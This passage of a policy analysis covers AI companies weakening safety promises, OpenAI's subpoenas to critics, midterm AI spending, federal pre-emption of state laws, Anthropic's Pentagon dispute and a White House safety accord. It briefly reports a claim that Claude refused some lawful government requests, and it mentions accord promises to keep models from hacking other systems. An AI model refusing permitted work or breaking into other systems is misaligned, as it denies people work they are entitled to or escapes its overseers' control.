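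But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made its promise in 2023. By 2026 the promise was also about to become harder to keep. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the next thresholds within two years. He could see no way to have the implied safeguards ready by then without a pause, possibly of several years, or something close to one. The gain from breaking the promise had risen sharply, but the penalty had not. The cage-free egg pledges failed in the same way when they came due.

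The change of government explains less about these companies' decisions than its timing suggests. Google removed its pledge 15 days after President Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The inauguration may have affected the date, but Google had already won its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract under President Biden. Anthropic cited an "anti-regulatory political climate", but Karnofsky did not think the poor prospects for regulation were news. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Defense Department when it changed its policy, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year.

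Google's case fits the theory that promises weaken once the people who demanded them lose interest or leave. The pledge was almost seven years old, and Google's staff had become much less able to defend it. Anthropic's case does not fit, because its critics were paying close attention and still could not prevent the change. The leaders of OpenAI's alignment team resigned after the company had refused the team's requests for computing power. Their departure therefore cannot have caused the refusals, though it left fewer people to insist on the promise.

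Anthropic seems to have chosen which parts of its promise to keep based on how much they would set it back. It kept the duty to pause mainly for situations where a pause would hurt it least, when it is far ahead or when its rivals are being careful too. The promise was also badly designed, with thresholds that were hard to apply and later safeguards that were mostly undefined. But Anthropic could have addressed those flaws by writing clearer tests or appointing an independent judge, without narrowing the duty to pause.

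### Revisions that can improve safety

Weakening a promise can sometimes improve a policy. Anthropic had promised to test its models thoroughly every three months, but found that the deadline forced staff to run frequent tests instead of improving the tests. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months, which reduced the number of tests it had promised but probably made each one more informative.

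Karnofsky described a similar problem with security. The old policy led Anthropic to focus on preventing the theft of its models, including by limiting how fast data could leave its network. He worried that this had drawn effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

Karnofsky also offers evidence that a policy can work without a threat to stop. Many departments had to work on Anthropic's defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes the company would not have achieved them without something like the old policy. He thinks staff did the work mainly because everyone knew it was a public goal that the leadership supported. But the old policy contained an implied threat, so its success cannot show that the new one will work as well without one.

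Williams and Freund initially opposed version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not have kept, and no other leading developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

The timing of a change helps test such claims. Anthropic made the February change before any model had reached the thresholds that would have forced a pause, Anthropic says, which gave critics time to respond. In 2025, it narrowed its security standard just before that standard applied, and a revision made that late is much harder to tell from an excuse. Google's removal of its weapons pledge fails a simpler test, because the company did not claim that the change would make anyone safer from its own products.

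After dropping the promise, Anthropic still halted some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, although nothing suggests that its policy required this. Security incidents prompted the pauses, so they do not contradict Karnofsky's earlier prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. A company may pause without a promise when it can see a specific danger, but the old policy was meant for dangers that nobody had yet seen.

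### Why neither reversal ended in court

Neither Google nor Anthropic faced an effective legal challenge. In 2018 Google said what it would not do but reserved the right to adapt, and it later changed its position publicly, so a state would have struggled to argue that the pledge was deceptive. The employees who won the pledge did not have it in a contract, and directors generally have wide freedom to decide what business a company pursues.

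SB 53 did not hold Anthropic to its promises either, because the company had published a separate framework to comply with that law and could have changed that framework too. OpenAI, by contrast, cannot end its MOU without the written consent of California's attorney general.

Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise to pause might have a legal claim. Courts sometimes enforce a promise even without a contract if it was clear, the other person reasonably relied on it, and that person lost something as a result. The exceptions in the policy would make it hard to prove that the promise was clear and that relying on it was reasonable, and an employee whose shares had risen in value would struggle to show a loss.

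A company may face more legal risk if it breaks a promise quietly rather than openly. While OpenAI left its computing-power pledge uncorrected, the pledge could have misled researchers who were deciding whether to join the team. But they would have needed internal records to prove they were misled, and their best witnesses would have been colleagues who, until May 2024, risked losing their equity if they criticised the company after leaving.

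## Political and legal resistance to outside pressure

Companies can also weaken the people who pressure them by raising critics' legal costs, spending money against the legislators who regulate them, or asking Congress to override state laws. Pressure can also push a company to abandon a safety commitment. In 2026 the US Defense Department shut Anthropic out of military work after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

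### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, the attorneys general were still reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, and California had not yet passed SB 53. That month, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at dinner time. Encode was one of the groups behind the bill and had also criticised the restructuring. Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, said OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served a separate subpoena on Encode.

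OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). On 19 August, a man brought legal papers to the door of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. OpenAI's demands included all his group's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

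OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. In an American lawsuit, each side can subpoena evidence from people and organizations outside the case without first asking a judge. The recipient can object that a subpoena is too broad, but usually needs a lawyer to do it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was preserving evidence and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

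Kwon's explanation justifies only part of what OpenAI asked for. OpenAI had reason to ask whether Musk had funded a group that supported him in court. But Calvin's messages about a state transparency bill would matter to the case only if Musk or his company had helped with the bill, and OpenAI could have asked about that directly. Johnston said his group had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and that it would have told OpenAI so if asked.

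He also said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project, a tiny nonprofit, because of news coverage of the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. The publicity also embarrassed OpenAI, whose head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, publicly criticised the tactic. No public court ruling appears to have settled whether the demands were too broad.

The subpoenas did not silence the groups known to have received them. Calvin waited to tell his story until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, but only because he did not want to distract from the bill. A few months later, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. Any deterrent effect would be on groups that decided not to criticise OpenAI, and those are almost impossible to count.

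### Election spending for and against regulation

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched in August 2025 to elect candidates who oppose a patchwork of state AI laws. Its main committee is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network copied the cryptocurrency industry's approach of punishing opponents and rewarding allies in both parties. The network has one arm for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

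On the other side, Public First Action, which supports stricter regulation, raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The spending figures and election results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
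|---|---|---|
| Major donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winning candidates | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress in June. He blamed AI "oligarchs", but his supporters at Public First spent almost twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future. Attack advertisements may have been more effective per dollar, or voters may simply have preferred another candidate, and one race is not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

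Leading the Future's higher success rate is also poor evidence of influence, because the group backed many candidates in safe seats and did much worse in close races. Its Republican arm and a linked committee spent about $4.8 million on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

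But Democrats did well almost everywhere in November, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), so Wiener and Rutinel might have won without outside money. By late October the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis that HR NEWS cited. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, where a national swing between parties matters much less.

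In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. That makes an alliance with the industry look risky for a politician, but it doesn't show how many voters care about safety frameworks, because the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose over electricity bills.

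The main purpose of such spending may be to discourage legislators from proposing AI laws at all, which the election results also don't measure. Wiener won and Bores lost, so legislators have mixed evidence about the political risk of proposing such laws. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, although in September 2026 Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million.

### Federal pre-emption

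Congress could override state AI laws all at once, which would be faster than defeating legislators one at a time. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a budget bill to withhold money from states that enforced AI laws over the next ten years. The Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). A second attempt failed that December, and in March 2026 Republican leaders hoped to attach pre-emption of state AI laws to a package of child-safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

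Trump had meanwhile signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the US attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, the director of the privacy group EPIC, objected that a president cannot abolish state laws (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). He was right on that point, because an executive order can direct federal lawyers and sometimes federal money, but pre-emption has to rest on the Constitution, a statute or powers that Congress has given an agency.

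Lawsuits can put pressure on a state before anyone wins. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new law relies mainly on notices, and EPIC said the law had lost "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already postponed the original act in 2025, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason for the change.

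#### The case for one national standard

Companies have a reasonable case for a single national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued at a debate in December 2026 that conflicting state rules are hard to follow and cost small businesses most. He gave the example of online safety laws that require a service to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data it could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Developers also usually train one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in California can affect people who cannot vote there.

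Even some opponents of broad pre-emption accept part of this. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said in the same debate that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wanted states to keep control of matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

The argument about small businesses is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties fall on very large developers. The two laws are also similar enough that one compliance team could handle both. But the burden will grow if many states add their own audits and definitions.

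The effect of federal preemption on enforcement depends largely on what Congress offers in exchange. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would stop states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. In return, large developers would have to undergo independent audits every six months and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53. Such a law could give officials more leverage than the state laws it replaced, but the audits, like the limits on states, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

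#### What states would still be able to do

The White House published its own proposal in March 2026. It would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

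| State power | White House proposal | FRONTIER Act, original version |
|---|---|---|
| Laws on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Lost | No new duties in these areas |
| Consumer-protection lawsuits over safety claims | Kept | Kept |
| Public nuisance lawsuits over dangerous tests | Unclear | Probably kept |
| Charity law, including the MOU with OpenAI | Probably kept | Probably kept |

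Nuisance law isn't specific to AI, but a court order about how OpenAI isolates its experiments comes close to regulating AI development. The White House proposal would also stop states from penalising developers for other people's crimes, which could weaken lawsuits over shootings.

Charity law has a better chance of surviving because it applies to every nonprofit, whatever it makes. California and Delaware could still supervise OpenAI's foundation and its charitable assets. OpenAI might argue that the power to halt a model's release amounts to a rule about AI development, but it accepted that term in an agreement, and its own safety committee holds the power. Charity law would not apply to Google or Meta because no nonprofit controls them.

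By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general pre-emption of state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and might proceed without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They will still lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Either party would therefore need the other's support to enact its version, and the state laws will probably stay in force in the meantime.

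### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company would not allow the military to use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses".

Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in February 2026. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, reportedly the first American company to get that label (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*). Military contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude in their Pentagon work, though they could use it for other purposes.

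The Pentagon argued that commanders need to know a system will perform a lawful task when they ask. Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the government. Anthropic replied that current models are not reliable enough to choose targets alone and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens privacy.

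Any customer can refuse a supplier's terms, and elected governments have a good claim to decide what their armed forces may lawfully do. But the Pentagon could have ended its own contract without restricting which AI model other companies used.

The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation under one statute was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That statute defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage government systems.

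On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other, broader statute. The majority held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it did not doubt the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

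The appeals court's reasoning could apply to any supplier whose safety limits stop a model from doing lawful military work. A company with such limits now risks losing business from the Pentagon and from other military contractors. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Anthropic kept these limits at a known cost, but it weakened its promise to pause dangerous development in the same month that the talks failed. A pause of several years could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers, a much larger loss than a $200 million contract. The limits were also easier to apply than the promise because they named two specific uses.

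OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Many users objected, and some switched to Claude. Within days Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Customers had unusual leverage because a close competitor had just publicly refused the same demand. The concession was small, since OpenAI kept the contract and outsiders could not see how the Pentagon applied the new wording.

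### The White House accord

Four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the one-page text, in which each company promised to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
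2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems;
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the findings and make sure the company acts on them.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. The accord states only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

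It also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that a company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls being audited, or give the auditor too narrow a task. Desai runs a business that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter standards, but Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a business partner, shows that the problem is real.

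On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by then. As with the Seoul deadline, companies face no penalty for missing these dates.

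The accord may have indirect legal effects. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), noted that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A person harmed by an AI system might cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could also be sued for deception.

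The companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards creates a different legal risk. Competitors who agree on how to develop their products can break antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026).

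The accord adds little to what OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators. It could matter more for xAI, which got an F in the July AI Safety Index. If the companies keep to the timetable, they will have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires them.

The accord does not override any state law, but companies could use it to argue that binding rules are unnecessary. Legislators have not accepted that argument so far. California enacted its laws on AI auditors in October, after the signing, and Trahan has since been making her bill stricter. The danger would be greater if Congress stopped states from regulating AI development and relied on the accord instead. None of the accord's four promises requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, so the public might never learn that a safeguard had failed.
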